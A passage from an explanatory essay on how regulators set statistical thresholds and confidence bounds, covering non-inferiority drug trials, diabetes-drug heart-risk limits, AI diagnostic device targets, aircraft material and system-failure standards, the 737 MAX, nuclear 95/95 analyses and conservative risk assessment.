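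The company then gives each drug to 600 patients. The old drug cures 80% and the new one 78%, so the new drug appears to be 2 points worse. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 6.6 points worse to 2.6 points better. Since even 6.6 points worse is within the 7-point margin, the new drug passes. If the old drug raises the cure rate by at least 14 points over no treatment, and the new drug is at most 6.6 points worse than the old one, then the new drug raises it by at least 7.4 points.

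With 300 patients per drug and the same cure rates, the interval would extend to 8.5 points worse and the drug would fail. Comparing only the estimate with the margin would be much more dangerous. In a trial with 50 patients per drug, a new drug that appeared 6 points worse would fall within the margin and pass, even though the interval would extend to more than 22 points worse and the drug could easily be useless.

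#### What the comparison takes for granted

The calculation assumes that the old drug still works as well as it did in the earlier trials. If bacteria have become resistant and the old drug's benefit has shrunk to 5 points, a new drug that is 6 points less effective is slightly worse than no treatment, even though it is within the margin. The new trial can't show this because nobody in it receives a placebo.

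Carelessness in a non-inferiority trial also helps the applicant. Suppose that the new antibiotic is really 9 points worse, but a third of the patients in both groups never take their tablets. The difference between the groups shrinks to about 6 points, which raises the drug's chance of passing the 600-patient trial from about 0.3% to 6%. In a trial meant to show that a drug beats a placebo, missed tablets make a good drug more likely to fail. A regulator therefore has more reason to check how patients were treated in a non-inferiority trial.

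The result also covers only the outcome that the applicant chose. FDA's *DxGoals* (2025), a software tool for analysing diagnostic tests, includes an invented comparison of two tests for the virus that causes cervical cancer. The margin requires test B to keep at least 95% of test A's ability to rule out disease. B's estimate is 102% and the lower end of its interval is 95.1%, so it narrowly passes. But B has an estimated 64% of A's ability to identify patients who probably have disease, and the upper end of the interval for that estimate is only 72%. Calling B "non-inferior" without naming the outcome would be misleading.

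#### How quality can erode

If each approved product becomes the comparison for the next, small permitted losses can add up. Fink called this by its common name, bio-creep. In the antibiotic example, a second replacement could be 7 points worse than the first and 14 points worse than the original, which could wipe out the entire proven benefit.

FDA's 2020 vaccine guidance set a margin of this kind. A later vaccine compared with a proven one could pass if the lower bound of the confidence interval for its relative efficacy was above −10%, which corresponds to 10% more cases than with the proven vaccine. The table shows what would happen if each new vaccine allowed 10% more cases than its predecessor.

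| Vaccine in the sequence | Efficacy if the first is 50% effective | Efficacy if the first is 95% effective |
|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 95% |
| Second | 45% | 94.5% |
| Third | 39.5% | 94.0% |
| Fourth | 33.5% | 93.3% |
| Fifth | 26.8% | 92.7% |

A strict threshold for the first vaccine therefore protects all the later ones. Starting from 95%, the erosion hardly matters.

The table is a worst case because a product that loses the full margin has only a 2.5% chance of passing each comparison. Products with smaller losses are more likely to pass. In the 600-patient trial, an antibiotic that is really 3 points worse than the old one passes about 39% of the time, and three such replacements in a row would lose 9 points. A regulator can prevent this by requiring every applicant to compare its product with the original or the best available treatment, and by deriving the margin from placebo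 trials each time.

### Heart risks of diabetes drugs

The rule can also set a maximum for harm. Until 2008, the FDA approved drugs for type 2 diabetes mainly because they lowered blood sugar. In 2007 the cardiologist Steven Nissen and the statistician Kathy Wolski reported 43% higher odds of heart attack among patients taking rosiglitazone, a widely used diabetes drug. Their evidence came from many small trials not designed to study heart attacks.

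FDA responded in December 2008 with two limits based on a risk ratio, which compares the rate of heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths among patients on the new drug with the rate in a control group. Before approval, a company had to show that the upper end of the ratio's two-sided 95% confidence interval was below 1.8. If the upper end was between 1.3 and 1.8, the company generally had to run a further trial after approval to show that it was below 1.3. As with the later vaccine rule, the estimate also mattered, and the agency warned that an estimated ratio of 1.5 would not be reassuring even with an upper bound below 1.8.

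The gap between the two ceilings made a large difference to the amount of testing. With two equal groups, the number of events (heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths combined) needed for 90% power, if the drug really has no effect on the risk, is about

events = 4 · (1.96 + 1.28)² / (ln R)²,

where *R* is the ceiling.

| Ceiling on the risk ratio | Events needed | Patient-years if 2% of patients have an event each year |
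|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 122 | 6,100 |
| 1.3 | 611 | 31,000 |

Showing that a drug meets the lower ceiling takes five times as much evidence. FDA required that evidence only after approval, so patients could use the drug during the larger trial, even though the drug might increase their cardiovascular risk by up to 80%.

The resulting trials were very large, and the main ones stayed well within the ceiling:

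| Drug | Patients | Risk ratio | Two-sided 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saxagliptin | 16,492 | 1.00 | 0.89 to 1.12 |
| Empagliflozin | 7,020 | 0.86 | 0.74 to 0.99 |
| Liraglutide | 9,340 | 0.87 | 0.78 to 0.97 |

Two of these drugs reduced the risk the companies had to rule out. Empagliflozin cut cardiovascular deaths by 38%, and doctors now also prescribe drugs of its type for heart failure. Without the requirement, the companies might never have run trials large enough to find these benefits.

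A ceiling on the risk of one kind of harm provides little information about others. Patients taking saxagliptin were hospitalized for heart failure 27% more often than those on placebo, but the main risk ratio did not include heart failure. Doctors learned of the problem only because the trial recorded additional outcomes.

By 2020 none of the completed trials had found an increase in heart attacks or other harm from blocked arteries. Further evidence had weakened the case against rosiglitazone, and the FDA had lifted most of its restrictions on the drug in 2013. In March 2020 the agency withdrew the 2008 guidance. It proposed instead that companies gather at least 4,000 patient-years of experience with a new drug before approval, including patients with heart or kidney disease. This gives a broader picture of safety with much less testing, but 4,000 patient-years is far too few to rule out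 a 30% increase in heart risk.

The change makes sense if the earlier trials help predict the safety of future drugs. After a long series of reassuring results, a regulator can reasonably consider a new drug of a familiar type less likely to harm the heart. That reasoning is weaker for a drug that works in a new way. The unexpected benefits also make the policy harder to judge, because counting only the harmful drugs it stopped would miss most of what patients gained from it.

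### Targets for AI diagnostic devices

Developers of diagnostic software often test it without a comparison group, by running it on patients whose condition experts have established and checking its accuracy against a numerical target. Two devices that FDA authorised in 2018 show how the agency treats such results. IDx-DR examines photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes and indicates whether a primary-care clinic should refer the patient, without a doctor interpreting the image. ContaCT, made by Viz.ai, checks brain scans for blocked large arteries and alerts a stroke specialist.

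| Device and measure | Target | Estimate | Two-sided 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDx-DR, sensitivity | 85% | 87.2% | 81.8% to 91.2% |
| IDx-DR, specificity | 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.3% to 92.7% |
| ContaCT, sensitivity | 80% | 87.8% | 81.2% to 92.5% |
| ContaCT, specificity | 80% | 89.6% | 83.7% to 93.9% |

When ContaCT was tested on 300 stored scans, the lower bounds of both confidence intervals were above its target. IDx-DR also met this standard for specificity, but only the point estimate of its sensitivity exceeded 85%. The lower bound was 81.8%, so IDx-DR would have failed a lower-bound rule with a threshold of 85% and passed one with a threshold of 80%. The published trial report still describes the device as having exceeded all its targets, so a claim that a device "met its target" can refer to either the point estimate or the lower bound.

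The trial analysed 819 patients, of whom 198 had the eye damage that IDx-DR was meant to find. At the same sensitivity, raising the lower confidence bound to 85% would have required about 900 patients with the damage, and so a trial more than four times as large. Whether a larger trial would have been worthwhile depends partly on what happens without the device. Many people with diabetes never have the recommended eye examination, and a case the device misses may be found at the next screening. The argument for a somewhat lower threshold is different for ContaCT, because doctors still read every scan as usual, and patients still get ordinary care if the device fails to raise an alert.

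#### Where a target comes from

The usefulness of a confidence bound depends on the target it has to clear. In *Statistical Considerations for Studies with a Performance Goal*, Li, Xu and Yan, who are statisticians at FDA, describe two kinds of target. An objective performance criterion comes from pooled data on a mature technology, and usually no single company can set one. A performance goal rests on weaker evidence. A single company often develops it for one application, although FDA advises against this. Li, Xu and Yan warn that the goal should not depend on how many patients the company can afford to test or on the device's own earlier results. A goal can also become outdated as other devices improve.

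A study without a comparison group can show that a device meets the goal, but not that it is better than existing care or even no worse. Li and colleagues consider such studies suitable when a randomised trial isn't feasible, for instance because there is no accepted treatment for comparison, or when engineers already understand the technology well. Such studies are a poor choice when results vary widely between groups of patients, because a single target can't suit every group.

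The same statisticians give an invented example of a device for two types of patient. The limit on serious complications is 22% for type A and 28% for type B. If 35% of future patients are type A, the combined limit is

0.35 × 22% + 0.65 × 28% = 25.9%.

Suppose the company struggles to recruit in exactly this proportion, and half its patients are type A. A device with complication rates exactly at both limits would now average 25.0%, and so appear better than it is. With 1,000 patients, its chance of passing would rise from about 3% to about 10%. Reweighting the results to match the real population corrects this error, but a device with a complication rate of 10% in type A and 32% in type B would still pass in a large enough study. Its average is 24.3%, although it exceeds the limit for type B, which includes most patients. Li and colleagues prefer a separate goal for each group when the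 groups are clearly distinct. The glucose monitor rule similarly sets a separate requirement for each range of readings.

### When FDA accepts more uncertainty

FDA's standard for high-risk medical devices is a "reasonable assurance" of safety and effectiveness, which allows different confidence levels. FDA's *Consideration of Uncertainty in Making Benefit-Risk Determinations in Medical Device Premarket Approvals* (2019) lists circumstances when the agency may accept more uncertainty than usual. They include a serious illness without good alternatives, a disease too rare for a large trial, patients willing to take the risk, and a reliable way to collect more data after approval.

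One of FDA's hypothetical examples is a device for a condition that resists current treatment. The device should benefit at least 70% of patients, and it benefits 74% in the company's trial. The table gives FDA's sample sizes needed for the lower confidence bound to exceed 70% at that success rate. The last column adds the approximate number of patients needed for a device with a true success rate of 74% to have an 80% chance of passing.

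| Uncertainty accepted | Chance of passing if the true rate is only 70% | Patients needed if 74% benefit in the trial | Patients needed for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 2.5% | 535 | 1,000 |
| Modest, with some further study after approval | 5% | 385 | 790 |
| High, with substantial further study | 20% | 125 | 360 |

FDA notes that its sample sizes don't account for statistical power. A device that really helps 74% of patients would show a success rate at least that high in only about half of trials, so a company that enrolled just 535 patients would have about an even chance of failing.

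The 70% threshold stays the same in every row, and only the confidence level changes. Accepting more wrongful approvals for these patients is consistent with the higher error rates that Montazerhodjat and Lo calculated for severe diseases. However, FDA stresses that its figures are illustrations, not policy, and that it would accept the highest level of uncertainty only in rare cases.

In another example, a laboratory test is faster than existing ones and spares patients an invasive procedure. Its estimated sensitivity should be at least 95%, with a lower bound of at least 89%. For specificity, the corresponding minimums are 97% and 95%. A study would need 600 people at the usual 97.5% confidence level for each lower bound, but only 400 at 95%. The reduction is smaller than in the first example because the agency relaxes the confidence level less.

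#### Evidence after approval

Approving a device early and studying it once it is in use works only if the study takes place. The FDA concedes that patients have little reason to join a trial when they can get the device without joining, and that this has hampered earlier studies. It therefore prefers to use registries or health records that already collect the data.

FDA can also set a deadline for the data as a condition of approval, require the label to mention the continuing study, and schedule a meeting of outside advisers for when the results are due. If the company misses the deadline, the agency can withdraw approval. These conditions keep the lower confidence level from becoming permanent and limit how long patients have to rely on weak evidence.

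Congress has created a humanitarian exemption for devices that treat conditions affecting no more than 8,000 people a year in the United States. A company applying for one must still show that the probable benefit outweighs the risk, but it does not have to provide reasonable assurance that the device is effective, and the law does not require it to collect data on effectiveness afterwards.

In return, the law limits companies' profits on such devices, and a hospital's review board must approve their use. Like the contracts proposed by Bates and colleagues, the profit limit deters weak applications, but it also reduces the reward for developing a device that works. The FDA acknowledges that these restrictions may have discouraged companies from using the exemption, and Congress has since relaxed some of them.

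## Bounds in aviation, structures and nuclear plants

FDA's thresholds mostly apply to an average or a rate, such as the share of glucose readings close to the laboratory value. Designers of aircraft structures worry more about the weakest parts, since one weak spar can break a wing even if the average spar is strong. They use a tolerance bound, which is a value that, with a stated confidence, at least a stated share of a population exceeds. For a quantity that is harmful when high, such as temperature, at least the stated share stays below the bound.

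### Strengths that almost every part exceeds

Suppose that the strength of an alloy follows a normal distribution, and that 100 specimens break at an average stress of 500 megapascals (MPa), with a standard deviation of 20 MPa. The lower 95% confidence bound on the average strength is about 497 MPa, but more than 40% of parts would be weaker than that. The tolerance bound that 99% of parts exceed is 446 MPa. With unlimited testing, the bound on the average would rise to 500 MPa, but the tolerance bound would rise only to 453 MPa, because parts would still vary in strength.

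The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires tolerance bounds for the materials of large aircraft under *§ 25.613 Material strength properties and material design values* in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations. If a component depends on a single member to carry its load, the design strength must be one that 99% of the material exceeds, with 95% confidence. If other members would safely take over the load, 90% is enough, at the same confidence.

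The lower figure for redundant structures makes sense if the members' strengths are independent. The chance that two members both fall in the weakest 10% is then 1%, the same chance the stricter rule allows for a single member. But members from the same bad batch would probably be weak together, just as separately written programs tend to fail on the same inputs.

The required number of specimens follows from the zero-failure formula, with a weak specimen in place of a failure. An engineer who knows nothing about the distribution can use the lowest of *n* specimens as the design strength. This value is too high only if all *n* specimens come from the strongest 99% of the material, which happens with probability 0.99ⁿ. For 95% confidence, that probability must be at most 5%:

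- 0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05 requires 299 specimens.
- 0.90ⁿ ≤ 0.05 requires 29 specimens.

An engineer who assumes a normal distribution can manage with fewer. The design strength is then the sample average minus a multiple of the standard deviation, and the multiple shrinks as the sample grows. For the alloy above, the results in MPa would be:

| Specimens | Strength that 99% exceed, with 95% confidence | Strength that 90% exceed, with 95% confidence |
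|---|---|---|
| 10 | 420 | 453 |
| 30 | 439 | 464 |
| 100 | 446 | 469 |
| Unlimited | 453 | 474 |

A company that tests only 10 specimens can still build the aircraft, but it needs parts about 6% thicker than if it had tested 100. Because weaker evidence makes the aircraft heavier rather than preventing its approval, each company can decide how much testing is worthwhile.

Design strengths calculated from the smaller samples depend heavily on the assumed distribution. Suppose a faulty heat treatment has left 2% of parts with a strength of about 400 MPa. A sample of 30 would contain none of these weak parts 55% of the time, and the engineer would then set the design strength near 439 MPa. A random sample of 299 would almost certainly include at least one weak part.

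The FAA rule does not prescribe a statistical method. It allows a higher design strength if the company tests a specimen of each item before use, because the company then does not have to infer that item's strength from the rest of the population. It also requires designers to consider temperature and moisture where these significantly affect an essential component. eCFR's *§ 27.613 Material strength properties and design values* sets the same 99% requirement for smaller helicopters. The British rule for gliders, CAA's *CS 22.613 Material strength properties and design values*, also requires design values to have a statistical basis, but the chance of an understrength structure need only be "extremely remote".

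#### Cracks and buildings

Aircraft engineers use a similar bound for inspections. They determine the crack length that an inspection method detects at least 90% of the time, with 95% confidence. An inspector can demonstrate this by finding 29 out of 29 cracks of that length. An inspector whose true detection rate is 98% would pass that test only 56% of the time. If the test has 46 cracks and allows one miss, the same inspector would pass 77% of the time. Engineers then assume that the inspection may have missed a crack of about this length, and schedule the next inspection before the crack could grow to a dangerous size.

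The Eurocodes, Europe's standards for structural design, start from a characteristic strength that 95% of a material should exceed. Their tables for deriving it from tests correspond to a confidence level of only about 75%. If no distribution is assumed, 75% confidence requires 28 specimens and 95% confidence requires 59. Designers then divide the characteristic strength by a safety factor, typically 1.5 for concrete and 1.15 for reinforcing steel. This factor also covers uncertainties that more specimens would not reduce, such as the difference between a test cylinder and the concrete in a finished building. Comparing confidence levels alone therefore understates how strict the Eurocodes are.

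### One catastrophic failure in a billion hours

FAA does not use a confidence bound for the failure of aircraft systems such as flight controls. Its Advisory Circular 25.1309 explains how applicants can comply with the rule on such systems. The worse the consequences of a failure, the rarer it has to be:

| Severity of the failure | Typical consequence | Highest average probability per flight hour |
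|---|---|---|
| Major | Much more work for the crew, discomfort for passengers | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion |

The strictest target comes from a rough calculation. Airliners once had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and system failures caused about a tenth of these. Regulators wanted new designs to have no more than one serious accident from system failures per 10 million flight hours, and assumed that an aircraft might have about 100 potentially catastrophic failures. Dividing the limit equally among them allowed each failure to occur no more than once per billion flight hours.

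Applicants cannot demonstrate a rate this low by testing before approval, so they calculate it from component failure rates. Suppose a flight-control channel fails once in 100,000 hours. A manufacturer can demonstrate that rate with about 300,000 failure-free hours, for example by running 100 units for four months. If two channels fail independently and either can control the aircraft, the chance that both fail in a given hour is one in 10 billion, a tenth of the target rate.

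The weak point is the assumption that the channels fail independently. If one channel failure in 1,000 comes from a cause that disables both, such as water in a shared compartment, the aircraft loses both channels about once in 100 million hours, ten times more often than the target allows. Testing to show that such shared failures are rare enough would again take billions of hours. Engineers therefore separate the channels physically, use dissimilar equipment and search the design for common causes. The circular also rules out designs in which any single failure would be catastrophic, whatever its calculated probability.

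The calculated probability is an estimate with no stated confidence level. If each channel actually failed three times as often as assumed, both would fail together nine times as often as calculated. Under the circular, such calculations supplement engineering judgement, so a result just inside the target should not be enough for approval on its own.

Software does not wear out, so component tests cannot supply a failure rate for it in the same way. Developers follow DO-178C, an industry standard that sets stricter requirements for software whose failure would be more dangerous. The highest level, for software whose failure could be catastrophic, has 71 objectives. For example, developers must trace every requirement to code and tests, and show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Meeting these objectives gives reasons to expect few faults but does not yield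 a probability of failure.

#### The assumption behind the 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Both had software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the aircraft's angle to the oncoming air was too steep. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. In both accidents that sensor gave false readings, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it.

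Boeing had classified unintended activation in normal flight as major, not catastrophic, because it assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and counter it. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that Boeing had checked this assumption in a simulator without simulating a faulty sensor, so its pilots did not face the several alarms that such a fault also sets off.

The classification determined how much evidence the design needed. Suppose a sensor gives a false reading of this kind once in 100,000 hours. That rate is acceptable for a major failure. The design would meet the target for a catastrophic failure only if pilots lost control in at most one in 10,000 such events. By the rule of three, demonstrating this would take about 30,000 realistic simulator trials without a crash. If 30 crews all recovered, the upper bound on their failure rate would still be about 10%.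 The error lay in the assumption about pilots, so a more precise figure for the sensor's reliability would not have revealed it.

Flight experience can refute a one-in-a-billion claim much sooner than it can confirm one. Airlines had fewer than 400 Boeing 737 MAX aircraft when regulators grounded the model. Even if each had flown 3,000 hours a year for two years, the fleet would have logged under 2.4 million hours. If the risk of this kind of crash had been one in a billion per hour, the chance of seeing even one in that time would have been about 0.2%. The first crash was therefore strong evidence that the original safety analysis was wrong. An FAA analysis after that crash estimated about 15 fatal accidents over the life of the fleet if nothing changed, but the aircraft kept flying until the second crash. Boeing later redesigned MCAS to compare two sensors and activate only once per event.

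### From prescribed pessimism to a stated bound

Nuclear regulators also rely on calculation, because repeatedly breaking a power reactor's pipes to test it is not feasible. In a loss-of-coolant accident, water escapes from the reactor and emergency pumps have to keep the fuel cool. eCFR's *§ 50.46 Acceptance criteria for emergency core cooling systems* limits the calculated temperature of the cladding, the metal tube around the fuel, to 2,200°F (about 1,200°C). It sets separate limits on cladding oxidation and hydrogen production.

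In the original rule of January 1974, the US Atomic Energy Commission dealt with uncertainty by prescribing pessimistic assumptions. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over its regulatory work a year later. eCFR's *Appendix K to Part 50* lists these assumptions, including that the reactor has been running continuously at at least 1.02 times its licensed power. Each assumption raised the calculated temperature, but nobody could say how unlikely the final result was.

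The NRC explained its change of method in the Federal Register (1988). Years of research had confirmed that real temperatures would be much lower than those calculated under Appendix K. The old method needlessly restricted the operation of some reactors and raised the cost of electricity. It could also lead to worse cooling systems and operating procedures, because engineers who design for an unrealistic accident may prepare badly for a real one.

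Since 1988, operators have been able to use a realistic model instead. They must compare it with experiments, estimate its uncertainty and show "a high level of probability" that the reactor stays within the limits. The NRC considered requiring extra caution beyond this but decided that doing so would defeat the purpose of a realistic calculation. It also kept Appendix K as an option indefinitely, arguing that large pipe breaks are so unlikely that the choice of method hardly affects the risk to the public.

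In 2000, NRC noted that most cooling evaluations still followed the old method, Appendix K. A realistic analysis costs money, and an operator whose reactor already passes may gain nothing from it. For others, the margin it revealed was valuable because it let them apply to run their reactors at higher power. NRC anticipated this and judged the added risk from a 5% power increase to be negligible. But a more accurate calculation does not by itself make a plant safer, and the operator may use up some of the safety margin it reveals.

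An operator must also report significant errors in its model, including errors that had made the reactor look less safe than it is. It must add up the sizes of the resulting changes in calculated temperature, regardless of direction, and report within 30 days if the total exceeds 50°F. Otherwise an error of 200°F in one direction could hide a similar error in the other. The NRC reasons that a large mistake in either direction raises doubts about the whole model.

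### The highest of 59 simulated accidents

"A high level of probability" usually means 95% probability with 95% confidence, known as the 95/95 criterion, according to *Integrated Safety Margin Quantification* (Yu, Zhang and Labeau, 2026). The analyst should have 95% confidence that at least 95% of the possible outcomes of a given accident stay below the limit. The probability reflects uncertain quantities that affect the accident's course, such as the size of the break, while the confidence level reflects the limited number of simulations.

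An analyst draws a random value for every uncertain input, runs the simulation, records the highest cladding temperature, and then repeats this with new values. If *n* runs are independent, the probability that all of them fall below the 95th percentile of the possible temperatures is 0.95ⁿ. For 59 runs,

0.95⁵⁹ = 4.8%,

so the highest of 59 results exceeds the 95th percentile with at least 95% confidence. With 58 runs the probability would be 5.1%, just too high. Engineers call this Wilks' formula, after the statistician Samuel Wilks. Like the calculation for aircraft materials, it needs no assumption about the distribution. It also needs no more runs for 50 uncertain inputs than for five, because only the final temperature matters.

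The highest result is usually well above the 95th percentile. In a test with a normal distribution, Hallee and Metzroth (2017), in *Evaluation of Wilks' One-sided Non-parametric Formula Against Analytical Parametric Methods*, found that the formula gave an average of 2.313 standard deviations above the mean, where the true 95th percentile is 1.645. That is about 41% too high. More runs reduce the excess, because the analyst can then discard the highest results and still have 95% confidence:

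| Simulations | Result used as the bound | Average percentile of that result |
|---|---|---|
| 59 | Highest | 98.3 |
| 93 | Second highest | 97.9 |
| 124 | Third highest | 97.6 |
| 1,000 | 39th highest | 96.1 |

A good plant can therefore fail the test when the number of runs is small. If only 1% of possible outcomes exceed the temperature limit, a fifth of what the criterion allows, all 59 runs will still stay below the limit only 55% of the time. Extra simulations usually cost much less than extra patients or miles, so the operator can plan a larger set. The regulator still needs to know how many sets the operator ran, since repeated attempts raise the chance of a lucky pass here too.

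#### What the simulations leave out

The confidence level covers only the random sampling of inputs. If the program calculates temperatures that are 100 degrees too low, even 59,000 runs will not reveal the error. *Quantifying Reactor Safety Margins*, by Boyack, Duffey and colleagues, describes a method for the NRC that also checks whether a program is suitable for the accident and whether results from small experiments apply to a full-sized reactor. When the NRC changed the rule, outside reviewers broadly approved of this method, but some doubted that anyone could demonstrate it fully. *Non-Parametric Order Statistics* also considers programs with errors beyond uncertain starting conditions, and concludes that Wilks-type methods can still provide good assurance of safety. That conclusion depends on having enough experimental data to judge how large the errors might be.

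Even realistic analyses usually keep pessimistic assumptions about which safety equipment works. Yu and colleagues show how much these assumptions can matter by simulating a pipe break in a typical pressurised-water reactor. Because their model of the core was too coarse to show local hot spots, they lowered the temperature limit from 1,200°C to 600°C.

| Emergency pumps working | Probability | Result |
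|---|---|---|
| Both high-pressure trains | 95.84% | Always below the limit |
| One high-pressure train | 4.04% | Always below the limit |
| Low-pressure trains only | 0.12% | Below the limit with 83.3% probability |

A 95/95 test of the last row alone would almost certainly fail. When each row is weighted by how likely it is, however, the probability of staying below the limit is 99.98%. The weighted figure describes the overall risk better, but its accuracy depends on the estimate that the high-pressure pumps fail 0.12% of the time. If a shared fault made that failure 50 times more likely, the probability of exceeding the limit would rise from 0.02% to 1%.

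#### Earthquakes

For earthquakes, nuclear engineers use a measure with the cumbersome name "high confidence of a low probability of failure", or HCLPF. It is the strength of shaking at which they are 95% confident that a component has at most a 5% chance of failing. If *A* is the shaking that the component would survive half the time, the usual formula is

HCLPF = A · exp(−1.65 · (β_R + β_U)).

Here β_R measures random variation between earthquakes and components, and β_U measures how uncertain the engineers are about *A*. A pump with *A* = 0.9 g (0.9 times the acceleration due to gravity), β_R = 0.25 and β_U = 0.35 has an HCLPF of about 0.33 g.

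The NRC expects a new plant as a whole to withstand at least 1.67 times the shaking in its design earthquake, or 0.5 g for a design earthquake of 0.3 g. A plant that depended on this pump would fall short, even though the pump would probably survive half of all earthquakes three times as strong as the design one. More research could raise the HCLPF by lowering β_U. If β_U fell to 0.1, the pump's HCLPF would reach 0.51 g, and it would pass without a design change.

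Few components have gone through enough shaking tests to estimate β_U statistically, so engineers often set it partly by judgement. The 95% here therefore expresses how confident the experts are. Unlike the 95% in the 59-run calculation, it does not guarantee that their method would be right in 95% of repeated tests.

### How caution compounds

Appendix K added caution at many separate steps. The same practice was common in estimates of cancer risk from pollution. These estimates multiply several uncertain quantities, such as a chemical's concentration, people's exposure to it and its potency. If an analyst uses a pessimistic value for each, the final estimate is more pessimistic than any of them.

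Suppose a risk is the product of three independent factors, each with a lognormal distribution (one whose logarithm is normal) and the same spread σ on the logarithmic scale. The 95th percentile of each factor lies 1.645σ above its median on that scale, so three of them together lie 3 × 1.645σ above the median of the product. But the spread of the product is only √3 · σ, because high values of one factor often coincide with low values of another. The estimate therefore lies

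3 × 1.645 / √3 = 2.85

standard deviations above the median, which is about the 99.8th percentile.

Finkel (1989), in *Is Risk Assessment Really Too Conservative?*, gives this result to correct a common exaggeration. Critics had calculated the chance of an underestimate by multiplying together a 5% chance for each factor. That gives the chance that all the factors are underestimates, but the product of the factors can also be too low if one is far too low and the others are slightly too high.

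| Factors set at their 95th percentile | Chance that the product is still too low | Critics' figure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 20 | 1 in 20 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 400 |
| 3 | 1 in 460 | 1 in 8,000 |
| 5 | 1 in 8,500 | 1 in 3.2 million |

Even with the correct figures, using the 95th percentile at each step is much more cautious than an agency might have intended. If three factors each have a 95th percentile five times their median, multiplying those percentiles gives 125 times the median risk, but the true 95th percentile of the product is only 16 times the median. An agency that wants 95% confidence should therefore combine the full distributions and then take the bound once, as the realistic reactor models do.

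#### Distorted priorities

Nichols and Zeckhauser (1986), in *The Perils of Prudence*, argue that such caution can make people less safe. Doubling each of five factors multiplies the estimated risk by 32. For perchloroethylene, a dry-cleaning fluid, they report that two plausible choices for each of three assumptions produced estimates that differed by a factor of 35,000. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) would normally have used the assumptions that gave the highest estimate.

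EPA exaggerates some risks more than others, so it can rank them in the wrong order. Suppose chemical A is twice as dangerous as chemical B, but EPA overestimates A's risk by a factor of two and B's by a factor of ten. B then appears two and a half times as dangerous as A. If the agency bans B and industry switches to A, more people get cancer.

Something similar nearly happened when EPA reduced lead in petrol in 1985. The agency expected the change to reduce the number of children with potentially hazardous lead levels by 150,000, and possibly to prevent 5,000 deaths a year among middle-aged men. Critics objected that it might increase benzene, which causes cancer. EPA had estimated the benzene risk by extrapolating from workers exposed to concentrations more than 1,000 times higher, but had counted lead's harm only near the levels at which researchers had observed it. The benzene estimate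 for service stations was under four cases a year, so the comparison still favoured removing lead. If the difference had been smaller, the unequal caution could have reversed the decision.

Nichols and Zeckhauser propose using the expected risk instead, on grounds similar to Claxton's objection to significance tests. Some of their criticism may have been too broad. *Risk Assessment at OSHA*, a letter replying to their article, says that the US workplace safety agency relied on best estimates, not upper bounds.

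*Conservative Versus Mean Risk Assessments* (Viscusi, Hamilton and Dockins, 1997) examined 141 hazardous waste sites in Superfund, the EPA programme for cleaning up contaminated land. EPA's cautious values for contaminant concentration, length of exposure and ingestion rates produced risk estimates 27 times as high as average values did. Tripling each of three factors that are multiplied together would have the same effect. With average values, over 40% of the sites that required cleaning would have moved into the range where cleaning is optional.

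EPA may still have had good reason to clean up those sites, because average values describe a typical person, while some people live beside a site for decades and drink from a contaminated well. *The Superfund Debate*, a review of Hamilton and Viscusi's later book in Issues in Science and Technology, objects that counting total cases gives little weight to severe risks for a few people. Whether to protect the average resident or the most exposed one is a decision about the threshold, and EPA makes it without saying so when it chooses cautious inputs.

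### The case for conservative estimates

Finkel accepts that some exposure assumptions were absurd, but he doubts that the final estimates were generally too high. His strongest argument is that the calculations left out important risks. They treated everyone as equally susceptible to cancer, whereas his own research suggested that 5% of people might be about 25 times more susceptible than average. They also usually ignored indirect exposure, such as breathing in chemicals that evaporate from a hot shower. Removing the cautious assumptions without accounting for the omitted risks could make the estimates less accurate.

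Not all the standard assumptions were cautious. EPA normally estimated the effect of low doses by drawing a straight line from the results at high doses, which both sides described as pessimistic. But for vinyl chloride, which causes liver cancer, a line based on the high-dose groups in animal tests gave one-ninth the potency of a line based on the low-dose groups.

Best estimates can also be unstable. Finkel analysed two imaginary animal experiments, identical except for one tumour. The most likely risk at a low dose was about 1 in 1.7 million in one and 1 in 10,000 in the other, a 174-fold difference. The upper confidence bounds differed by only 25%. A regulator using the best estimate could reach the opposite decision if a pathologist missed one tumour.

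Expected risk, which Nichols and Zeckhauser recommend, avoids some of this instability, but it isn't always lower than a confidence bound. A very uncertain factor has a small chance of an enormous value, which raises the average. The table gives results from the formula for three lognormal factors at two degrees of uncertainty, as multiples of the median risk. The second degree of uncertainty matches an example from Finkel in which each factor could be 100 times higher or lower than its best estimate.

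| 95th percentile of each factor | Expected risk | 95th percentile of the product | Three 95th percentiles multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times its median | 4 | 16 | 125 |
| 44 times its median | 2,800 | 710 | 86,000 |

In the second row, the expected risk is four times the 95% bound, so a regulator who switched from the bound to the expected value would become stricter. Multiplying the three pessimistic values is still far too cautious by either standard.

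New research has often lowered official risk estimates. According to Resources' *Has Risk Assessment Become Too Conservative?*, every re-evaluation proposed by the late 1980s lowered the estimate, generally by about a factor of ten. Finkel replies that this pattern may reflect which chemicals companies chose to study. In 1987 EPA cut its potency estimate for the solvent methylene chloride by a factor of 8.8, using an industry model that set each of 46 biological quantities at a single best value. When two government scientists let those quantities vary over plausible ranges, they found a more than 5% chance that the original estimate had been too low.

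Finkel's argument justifies allowing for omitted risks, but not hiding the allowance in unrelated assumptions, where nobody can tell whether it is too large or too small. An agency could calculate a realistic distribution, take one bound from it and add a stated safety margin for what the model leaves out, as building designers do when they divide a characteristic strength by a separate safety factor. For some omissions the margin would be little better than a guess, but other people could at least criticise it.

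Finkel also concedes that conservative rules can discourage research. If an agency announces that it will use whichever animal study gives the highest risk, a company has no reason to pay for another study, because the result could raise the official estimate but not lower it. A confidence bound calculated from all the valid studies gives the company more reason to pay for one, since more data on a safe chemical would tend to lower the bound.

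## Counting evidence gathered before the test

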